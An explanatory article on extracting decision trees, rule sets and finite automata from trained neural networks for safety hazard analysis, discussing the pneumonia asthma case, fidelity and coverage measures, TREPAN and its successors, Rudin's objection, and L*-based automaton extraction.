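# Reconstructing the decision logic of a neural network for safety analysis, and how far the result can be trusted

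## What a reconstruction is and why safety analysts want one

A reconstruction of a neural network is an inspectable model of how the trained network turns inputs into answers. People build it after training, because training produces only a long list of numbers, without stating the rules they implement. A reconstruction can be a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, an automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input), a Boolean circuit or a diagram of interacting parts. It may match the network exactly or approximately, or cover only some of what the network does. Safety engineers want such a model because their methods start from a description of what each part of a system is for, and a trained network has no such description.

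### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a large American research project on cost-effective health care compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The savings could be large because hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care, according to figures cited in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). Twenty years after the project, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described why the project never tried its most accurate models, which were neural networks, on patients.

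One of the competing methods was a rule learner, a program that searches records for rules of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". On one of the project's data sets, it learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

The rule matched the records, but it would have been dangerous to follow. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. An admission policy based on the rule would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

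The accuracy the project gave up by dropping the neural networks depends on the data set. Caruana and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one data set the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weighted score for each feature. This was probably the smaller set, with 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing, on which Cooper and colleagues (2005) compared eleven models and found a special kind of neural network the best. On the other set, with 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 died, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The gap also looks modest by another measure. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning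 methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, measured the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. The rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma entry from the records. They rejected the network because nobody could list the other patterns of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that might learn that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the project went ahead with it because a person can find the weight on asthma in that model and change its sign.

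The asthma rule came from a rule learner trained on patient records in parallel with the network, although people often tell the story as if it came from the network itself. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the network had "certainly" learned the same thing. The inference is reasonable, since logistic regression had learned it, and so did a newer model that they trained on the larger data set in 2015. But they report no check on the network itself. A simple check would have been to run the network twice on each patient's record, once with the asthma entry at "yes" and once at "no", and compare the two risks. (A careful version would also change the patient's number of chronic conditions, a separate input that counts asthma.) The project's 1990s publications on the rule learner list asthma among its inputs but don't print the rule, so the evidence for the episode is the 2015 account and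 the pattern's reappearance in the newer model.

That newer model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and a person can look at each curve. It showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana wrote in the abstract of a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the old network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

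### Inside the network, and two ways of getting at it

The pneumonia network of 1997 was tiny by later standards: 63 inputs, eight neurons in the middle, one output and about 600 weights.

A neuron is a small formula that multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. The pneumonia network used a smooth curve as the fixed function. Many later networks use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and no constant. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1.5 and an activation of 1.5, while inputs of 0.2 and 1 give a sum of −0.6 and an activation of 0. Neurons are arranged in layers and take the activations of earlier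 layers as their inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the right answers in the training data.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. The pneumonia network produced a number between 0 and 1, and became a classifier once someone chose a threshold to separate low risk from high risk.

A doctor would learn little from reading the network's six hundred weights, even though they would fit on a few sheets of paper. Cooper and colleagues remarked in 1997 that it is hard to tell what a trained network has learned by inspecting it. No single weight corresponds to a statement about asthma, because each middle neuron mixes the asthma entry with the other 62 entries, so that entry's effect on the output depends on the rest of the record.

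Ablation is one way to find out what a neuron does. The researcher switches the neuron off, or replaces its activation with a neutral value such as its average, and sees how the output changes. This can show that the neuron matters for certain inputs, but a person still has to judge what it represents.

Ablation needs access to the network's interior, but only some reconstruction methods do. A query-only method feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and fits a simpler model, the surrogate, to them. An internal method uses the network's weights or activations. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 132 methods for extracting rules and similar structures from trained models, follows older papers in calling the first kind "pedagogical" and the second "decompositional". Nearly half of the methods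 are query-only. These work, in principle, on any model that can be queried, while each internal method suits one type of model, sometimes only networks with a fixed number of layers. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the methods, so an analyst who wants to repeat a published reconstruction will often have to write the program first.

The pneumonia rule learner belonged to neither kind because it learned from each patient's recorded outcome, "died" or "survived". If the same program were run with the network's predictions in place of those outcomes, it would be a query-only method, and its rules would describe the network.

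### What hazard analysis asks of a component

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, and hazard analysis is the search for such states and their causes. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, describe two of its techniques. In function failure analysis, the analyst takes each function of a component and asks how the system would be affected if the component did not perform it or performed it wrongly, and which design change would help. In a software hazard and operability study, the analyst applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "late", to the system one at a time to look for failures that nobody had considered.

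The first step is easy for the pneumonia predictor, whose function is to estimate a patient's risk of death. If it gives no estimate, the doctor decides unaided. If the estimate is too high, a patient spends a week in hospital unnecessarily, and if it is too low, a patient who needs intensive care goes home.

The analyst then asks how an estimate could come out too low. In a conventional program, one routine reads the age, another checks the laboratory values, and a third adds points for each chronic disease, so the analyst can examine how each might fail. The next level down in the network consists of eight neurons, and nobody assigned a function to any of them. The analysis therefore can't go past the network's inputs and outputs. Kurd and Kelly attribute this to the way ordinary networks spread their behaviour across the weights.

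A reconstruction would supply the missing level, but analysts would still have to decide which of the behaviours it lists are hazards, since that depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model with the asthma pattern suits a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose their care.

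Kurd and Kelly set out four criteria, G2 to G5, for a network in a safety-critical role. These fall under an overall goal, G1, that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function in its context.

- G2: the network has learned the right mapping from inputs to outputs, or at least a correct part of it.
- G3: its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil answers that were right before.
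- G4: it tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. (They regard this one as optional, depending on the application.)
- G5: it produces no hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of the input.

For G5, Kurd and Kelly suggest monitors or bounds on the output. These would not have caught the asthma error, because a low risk score is an ordinary output and is wrong only for the particular patient who receives it. G2 is the criterion that calls for a reconstruction. Kurd and Kelly hold that query-only methods treat the network as a black box and therefore cannot support a satisfactory argument for G2. Internal methods, which analyze the neurons and weights, might support one.

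They offer little argument for this claim, and as stated it is too strong. If a network has 20 yes/no inputs, about a million queries fully determine which function it computes, and examining the weights would add nothing on that question. The claim is more convincing when there are too many possible inputs to query. The pneumonia records had 28 two-valued entries, which alone allow 268 million combinations, and another 17 measurements on continuous scales. An analyst can query only a sample of these inputs and has to guess what the network does on the rest.

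### What testing can show

Sampling is a form of testing, and testing provides evidence. Kurd and Kelly ask for arguments from both analysis and testing. The pneumonia models did well when Cooper and colleagues tested them in 1997 on 4,352 patients who were not in the training data. For nearly every model, only one or two patients died among the tenth it rated safest, about 435 people.

The same test would not have revealed the problem with the asthma pattern. The test patients came from a random sample of the same hospital records, so the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive treatment. The test would have counted a low risk score for an asthmatic patient as a good prediction, and a larger test set would have confirmed the pattern.

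Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), and they saw the general difficulty. Their database held only hospital patients, so "low risk" meant low risk with hospital care. To advise on home treatment, they had to assume that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse outside it. Cooper and colleagues stated much the same assumption in 1997. It fails for patients with asthma. A direct test would assign patients at random to hospital or home, which Cooper and colleagues rule out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. But a doctor who reads "asthma lowers risk" can see that something is wrong without a trial.

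A test measures how often a model's answers match the outcomes in one population under one regime of care, so it cannot show that they will still match once the model's advice changes that care.

### Fidelity, coverage and omission

A reconstruction needs a test of its own, against the network this time. Let N(x) be the network's answer to an input x, R(x) the reconstruction's answer, and D the distribution from which the inputs come. The fidelity of the reconstruction is

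F = Pr[R(x) = N(x)], for x drawn from D.

Analysts estimate fidelity by drawing a number of inputs and counting the share on which the surrogate and the network agree, whether or not N(x) is the right answer. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to the pneumonia network would reproduce any asthma error the network made, as the analyst wants it to.

Coverage is the share of inputs, again drawn from D, for which the reconstruction gives an answer. The two figures should be read together, because rules that apply to 60% of inputs and agree with the network on 99% of those match its output on only 59.4% of all inputs. A default answer can hide low coverage. The pneumonia rule learner classified every patient who matched no rule as high-risk, so it gave an answer even for patients about whom it had learned nothing.

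An omission is something the network does, or a part it uses, that is absent from the reconstruction. (Researchers who study circuits, subsets of a network's parts that carry out one task, have related measures called faithfulness and completeness.) A reconstruction with high fidelity can still have omissions, because fidelity is an average. For example, when Ambrosino and colleagues weighted both kinds of error equally, their rule set classed 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk. A one-line reconstruction of that rule set, "every patient is at low risk", would have 98.9% fidelity but would omit the rule set's decisions to keep the other 47 patients in hospital. The rule set itself was 89.9% accurate, but it classed 422 of the 451 patients who died as low risk.

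Rare conditions have the same effect, but less visibly. Suppose an analyst compares a reconstruction with its network on 10,000 test cases, and one case in 2,000 meets a particular condition. The condition will appear about five times. If the reconstruction gets all of those cases wrong and every other case right, its measured fidelity is still 99.95%. In a test set the size of the pneumonia study's, the condition would appear about twice, and there is an 11% chance that it would not appear at all.

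What if the tests show no disagreement whatever? Let p = 1 − F be the true rate of disagreement, and let the analyst draw n inputs independently from D. The chance that all n agree is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes, and at 95% confidence the analyst rules out every p that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest p left standing satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

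Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand tests without a disagreement therefore put the disagreement rate below about 0.03%. This rules out a reconstruction that always fails on a one-in-2,000 condition, which would disagree 0.05% of the time, but not one that always fails on a one-in-5,000 condition. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests.

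The inputs have to be independent of one another and new to the surrogate, which will naturally agree with the network on cases that were used to build it. For each of the 1,008 patients who had been in hospital with pneumonia more than once, Ambrosino and colleagues kept only the first episode, which was sensible because two records of one person are not independent. Successive frames of a video are even less independent.

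The bound applies only to inputs drawn from D, because p is the rate of disagreement under that distribution and the derivation uses the same p for every draw. Suppose one patient in 10,000 at the test hospitals has a certain condition, and the reconstruction disagrees with the network on exactly those patients. There is about a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will show no disagreement, in which case the analyst will report a disagreement rate below 0.03%. If a specialist clinic where one patient in 50 has the condition then adopts the system, the reconstruction will disagree with the network on 2% of patients there, nearly seventy times the bound, even though neither the network nor the reconstruction has changed.

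An analyst can partly address this problem by choosing which cases to sample. If the reconstruction and the network agree on 3,000 cases of the rare condition, the bound on their disagreement rate for that condition alone is 0.1%, however rarely it occurs outside the sample. But the analyst has to identify the condition first, and the pneumonia network was kept from patients because of patterns that nobody could identify.

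## A decision tree learned by questioning the network

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each internal node holds one test, such as "is the patient over 65?", and the result decides which branch to follow. The leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Anyone can see why the tree gave its answer by retracing the path. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a program that builds such a tree to imitate a trained network. TREPAN is a query-only method, and researchers still compare new methods with it thirty years later.

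### How TREPAN grows the tree

Ordinary tree learners, such as C4.5, work from a fixed set of examples with known answers. Each test divides the examples among the branches, so tests near the bottom are chosen using very few of them. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 patients. If each test splits them evenly, a node four levels down has about 19. TREPAN doesn't run out of examples, because it can make up new inputs and get the network's answer to each.

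The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on all the training examples and replace the recorded answers with the network's. Create a tree with a single node, the root, and put it in a queue.
2. Take the node at the head of the queue and collect at least 1,000 inputs that reach it, making up new ones if there are too few training examples.
3. Find the test that best separates the classes among these inputs, and place it at the node.
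4. Create a child node for each outcome of the test. If the network gives nearly all inputs at the child the same class, the child becomes a leaf. Otherwise it joins the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

TREPAN makes up an input by drawing a value for each feature separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data, and uses only values that satisfy the tests on the path to the node. Drawing separately ignores correlations between features, so on the pneumonia records it could combine the age of a 20-year-old with the chronic illnesses of an 85-year-old. The network would still give an answer for this patient, and the tree may use some of its few tests to match the network on patients who don't exist.

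TREPAN scores possible tests by their gain ratio, which is based on entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes at a node are. For two classes, entropy is 1 when the mix is even and 0 when only one class is present. A test's gain is how much it lowers the average entropy, and the gain ratio divides this by the entropy of the split. Suppose half of 1,000 inputs are high-risk, and a test splits them into two groups of 500, one 90% high-risk and the other 10%. The average entropy falls from 1 to 0.47, a gain of 0.53. Because the groups are equal in size, the entropy of the split is 1, so the gain ratio is also 0.53.

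TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature and tries to extend it into an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. For example, a test might require at least two of three conditions: over 65, fast breathing, and low blood pressure. A tree with one condition per test needs five tests to express this. The format also suits neural networks, because a neuron that gives equal weight to several yes/no inputs and responds above a threshold computes an m-of-n test. TREPAN adds conditions one at a time, using the gain ratio to choose among the possible changes. It can change 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c}, which is easier to pass, or to 3-of-{a, b, c}, which is harder.

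In step 4, "nearly all" means, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs at the node get the same class.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on heart disease records, votes in the US Congress and two kinds of DNA data. One DNA task was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts to copy a gene, and the other was to recognise regions that code for proteins. The networks were small, with at most 40 neurons between the inputs and the output. All percentages in the table come from test examples, and the tree sizes are averages.

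| Data set | Examples | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
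| Voting | 435 | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On every data set, TREPAN's tree, which imitated the network, was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests, but each test can hold several conditions. The ten tests in the protein-coding tree contained 36 conditions in total.

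In the promoter results, the tree's fidelity is lower than its accuracy. Of the 468 examples, the network was wrong on about 44, the tree was wrong on about 58, and the two disagreed on about 67. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. Since the tree made 14 more mistakes than the network, the network was right in about 40 of the disagreements and the tree in 26 or 27. The tree therefore gave the correct answer on about 60% of the cases that the network got wrong, so someone who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would have missed most of the failures.

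### Why rare cases come last

TREPAN doesn't handle the nodes in its queue in order of arrival. It sorts them by the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

and expands the node with the highest score first. Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at n and get the wrong answer from the tree, where "wrong" means different from the network's. The scores of all the leaves add up to 1 − F, the overall rate of disagreement. Expanding the node with the highest score is a sensible way to raise average fidelity with few tests.

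It also puts rare cases at the back of the queue. Suppose one input in a thousand reaches a certain node, and the tree agrees with the network on only half of those inputs. The node scores 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Another node receives 40% of all inputs, and the tree already agrees with the network on 98% of them. It scores 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, sixteen times as much, so TREPAN expands it first. If this halves the disagreement and leaves two child nodes with scores of 0.002 each, both still come before the rare node. Even with a fidelity of zero, the rare node would score only 0.001, so TREPAN may reach a limit of 15 tests without ever expanding it.

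The rare group in this example has its own node, but a rare condition inside a large node can be lost without ever entering the queue. If a node with a reach of 0.4 becomes a leaf when 95% of its inputs share a class, the tree can be wrong about the other 5%, which is 2% of all inputs. And if one input in 2,000 at a node meets some condition, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no such input, and then TREPAN can't choose a test for it.

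An analyst could change the order by multiplying each score by the harm that a disagreement at the node might hide. With a weight of 20, the rare node would score 0.01 and come first. But the analyst would have to know which rare nodes to weight heavily.

Average fidelity can also be misleading for large groups. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of four other surrogate methods separately by sex or race, on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below the average. Giving these groups more weight while fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

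### Two recent successors

In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) build a tree that gives extra weight to rare classes. If class i has N_i examples and class j has N_j, the penalty for mistaking an i for a j is (N_i + N_j)/N_i. With 100 examples of a rare class and 900 of a common one, the penalty is 10 for mistaking rare for common and about 1.1 for the opposite mistake. A leaf with 20 rare and 80 common examples then gets the rare label, because the total penalty for that label is about 89, compared with 200 for the common label.

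CORTEX's costs help the surrogate reproduce rare answers, but they don't help with rare kinds of input. If the pneumonia network rated an asthmatic patient as low-risk, the costs would make the surrogate less likely to reproduce that rating, because low-risk is the common answer.

Kopanja and colleagues tested CORTEX on eight public data sets with 1,000 to 8,124 examples each, using networks with one or two layers of neurons between input and output. For the two-layer networks, CORTEX reached a fidelity of 0.84 to 0.999 with an average of 10 to 53 rules. TREPAN's fidelity ranged from 0.41 to 0.99.

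These figures are probably too high. Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the network's answers on the test data, and they seem to have measured fidelity on the same data. An ordinary decision tree, included for comparison, scored 1.0 on all eight data sets, as a tree that had memorised the answers would. The comparison with TREPAN looks unreliable for another reason. The average number of TREPAN rules is between 1,505 and 1,530 on every data set, rises steadily from the first data set listed to the last, and has a standard deviation of about 885 each time. Failing to reset a counter between runs would produce this pattern. If so, the real trees had only about four rules each, which would help to explain their low fidelity.

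*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search instead of growing a tree. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets, favours those that match the network's answers most often, and recombines and alters them for 200 generations. Each rule casts a weighted vote for a class if all its conditions hold. The class with the highest total wins, and a default rule covers everything else. A second version also favours short rule sets, which reduced the average size from 39–197 conditions to 1.5–14.

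The networks had two layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and predicted breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues trained them on patients whose measurements lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, then tested the networks and the rules on other patients from the middle and on patients from the tails. In the tails, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine comparisons. The largest gap was on breast cancer with the 80% split, where the rules were right for 90.9% of tail patients and the network for 75.9%. The researchers conclude that the rules capture general principles and can therefore generalise better than the network they imitate.

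The accuracy figures support the claim that the rules did better in the tails, but the network may have contributed little to this. The same search can evolve rules directly from the recorded diagnoses, without any network. When it also favoured short rule sets, these rules too beat the network in seven of nine comparisons, and they beat NeuroRule's in five. Short rules seem to work well for unusual patients whether or not the rules are derived from a network.

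The result is bad news for someone who wants to know what the network does. Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy against the diagnoses, not their agreement with the network, but the accuracy gap limits fidelity. If the rules are right 15 percentage points more often than the network, the two must disagree on at least 15% of tail patients, so fidelity there is at most 85%. The network was wrong on 24.1% of tail patients, and the rules were right on at least 15.0 of those percentage points, so the rules fail to reproduce at least 62% of the network's errors in the tails. On patients from the middle, where the network made no mistakes, the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity, and an analyst who tested only those patients would have had no warning that fidelity was lower in the tails.

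A rule set that corrects the network's mistakes is a worse description of it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a classifier for items in a graph, treats every disagreement with the model as a fault in the rules, which is the right convention for this purpose. In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules on random inputs that were spread over the whole range of each feature and labelled by the network. These rules were usually less accurate on real patients. They suggest that the network draws its boundaries badly where it had little training data, and that the rules copied those boundaries. If so, the less accurate rules may well describe the network better.

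### Agreement with the network is not agreement with the world

The opposite mistake is to take high fidelity as a sign that the surrogate has captured what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tests this assumption on networks that predict a number instead of a class. The surrogate g is a linear formula, fitted to the predictions of the network f, and its fidelity is

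λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the formula reproduces. Accuracy uses the same measure, R², with the true values in place of the network's predictions.

On a data set of medical insurance costs, the network had an accuracy of 0.87, while a linear formula fitted directly to the data reached 0.78, so the network had learned something useful that a linear formula can't express. The surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour, with a fidelity of 0.92, but not the part that made the network better than the formula. The surrogate's accuracy was only 0.67, which was lower than the formula's.

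The last gap is suspiciously large. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all three models on one large sample, the figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.98, and training should not have left such an easy gain. Some of the gap probably comes from small samples or differences in fitting. The general point doesn't depend on the size of the gap, since λ(f) contains no true values.

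In an experiment on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in that range and nearly the same in the top 10%, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range and slightly more accurate in the top 10%. Measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network had become unreliable at high incomes.

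Eshbaugh tested only linear surrogates, but the argument also applies to classifiers. If a network with two possible answers is 90% accurate and a tree agrees with it on 92% of inputs, the tree's accuracy can be anything from 82% to 98%. A safety analyst therefore needs to compare the tree with the network to see whether the tree describes it fairly, and separately compare the network with the real world to see whether the network's behavior is acceptable.

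### Rudin's objection

The best-known argument against relying on surrogates is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation misrepresents the model for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and since users can't tell which tenth, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Rudin concludes that models used for high-stakes decisions should be understandable from the start.

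The argument works against approximate surrogates, but it doesn't show that every surrogate must be wrong, because two models can compute the same function in different forms, one easier to read than the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that converts a tree ensemble, a model that combines the answers of many trees, into a single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble for every input. Rudin would reply that the ensemble was therefore already interpretable. That stretches the meaning of "interpretable", because people can't follow hundreds of trees at once, but they may be able to follow the single tree if it is small enough.

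Her claim that nobody can tell which tenth is wrong is also too pessimistic for trees. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning about decision trees, treats fidelity as a property of each leaf. A tree with 90% fidelity might have several leaves at 99% and one at 60%, so the analyst would know to distrust the last one. If real cases seldom reach a leaf, the analyst can generate as many inputs as needed to test it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares surrogates with the idealised models of science and holds that they can give real understanding if people know where and how they depart from the original. Measuring fidelity leaf by leaf meets part of that condition. But a leaf's fidelity is still an average, and the 1% of wrong answers in a 99% leaf may all concern the same kind of patient.

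A more important problem, according to Rudin, is that a surrogate may give the same answers as the model for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can also agree closely with a network without showing a feature that the network relies on.

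Interventions can settle which features a model uses, which more agreement tests on the same kind of data cannot do. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large networks for data in tables, accepts a simple rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes both agreement tests and an intervention test. In the intervention test, the researcher disables the parts of the network that the rule does not mention and checks whether the rule still matches the output. This requires access to the network's interior. An analyst who can only query the network can still change one input at a time, such as the asthma entry in the pneumonia records.

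One reply to Rudin is to deploy the extracted model and stop using the network. Balagopalan and colleagues mention this use of surrogates, and NeuroRule's results in the tails make it attractive. Disagreement with the network then no longer matters, because the tree is the system under analysis, and an analyst can read and edit it. Replacing the network with the tree lost 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points of accuracy on Craven and Shavlik's data sets. This approach is consistent with Rudin's conclusion that a readable model should make the decisions, and differs only in how that model is obtained. She would train it directly on the data, and she maintains that this usually loses little or no accuracy for structured data with meaningful features. C4.5's results in 1995 did not support her claim, but it was a weaker learner than those available now.

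Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend approximate surrogates as aids for the people who use a model (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output. They also concede that in some studies explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on a model or made joint decisions worse. A hazard analysis has to look for exceptions, and even the favourable results concern typical cases.

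For safety work, a better reply is to use the surrogate only to find faults. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, note that a conflict between an extracted rule and expert knowledge can be an essential sign of a problem in the model. Rudin objects that the fault may lie in the surrogate, so people now have two models to troubleshoot. However, an analyst can test a specific suspicion on the network itself. If a tree contains the rule that asthma lowers risk, the analyst can switch the asthma entry and see whether the network follows the same pattern. If it doesn't, the rule was a false alarm that took an afternoon to check. If it does, the analyst has found a fault in the network, regardless of the tree's fidelity. The analyst can't run this check for a fault that the tree leaves out, because there is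 no rule to test.

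## Finite automata extracted from networks that read sequences

TREPAN's trees suit inputs with a fixed list of features, such as patient records. Other networks read sequences of any length, such as lines of text or series of commands, and a finite automaton is a more natural model for these. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata from trained networks and found simple errors in several networks that had scored 100% in testing.

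### Automata and recurrent networks

A finite automaton has a limited number of states, including one start state and some accepting states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. For example, four states are enough to recognise strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, because the automaton only has to track whether each count is odd or even. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises exactly.

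A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. It holds a list of numbers, the state vector, and computes a new vector from the old one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the vector into "accept" or "reject". The network therefore works like an automaton, but its states are points in a space of perhaps a hundred dimensions, too many to list. Weiss and colleagues used GRUs and LSTMs, two common designs with extra formulas that control which parts of the vector each symbol overwrites.

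### How L* learns an automaton

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown regular language through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and the entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because the same continuation gives different results. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) illustrates the algorithm with the language of even a's and even b's, which takes four steps to learn:

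1. L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string belongs to the language, so the entry is 1. The strings a and b both get 0, which matches no existing row, so L* makes a the second state and queries aa (1) and ab (0).
2. Adding one symbol to either prefix now always gives a row that is already in the table, so L* proposes an automaton with two states. In this automaton, b leads from the start to the same state as a, and another b changes nothing.
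3. The automaton rejects bb, which belongs to the language. With bb as the counterexample, L* adds the suffix b as a column. The rows of a and b now differ, so b becomes the third state.
4. The new automaton accepts aba, which has only one b. L* adds the suffix a, which separates ab from a and produces the fourth state. The next equivalence query finds no error.

The final table has one row for each state:

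| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any regular language, L* eventually returns the smallest automaton that recognises it.

### Replacing the equivalence query

The program can answer a membership query by running the string through the network. It can't answer an equivalence query this way, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough model of the network. To build this model, they divide the space of state vectors into regions and treat each region as a single state, starting with the whole space as one region.

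The program explores the network and the proposed automaton in parallel. For each symbol, it computes the network's next vector, notes its region, and notes the automaton's next state. It goes no further from a region it has already visited. The exploration can run into two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the automaton classify the current string differently. The string is then a counterexample.
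- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. Because L* proposes only minimal automata, some suffix must separate the two states. The program adds this suffix to both strings and runs them through the network. If the automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region contains two vectors that the network treats differently, so the program splits the region and starts exploring again.

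If the exploration ends without a conflict, the program accepts the automaton. This is an internal method because it needs the network's state vectors, although L* itself only needs queries.

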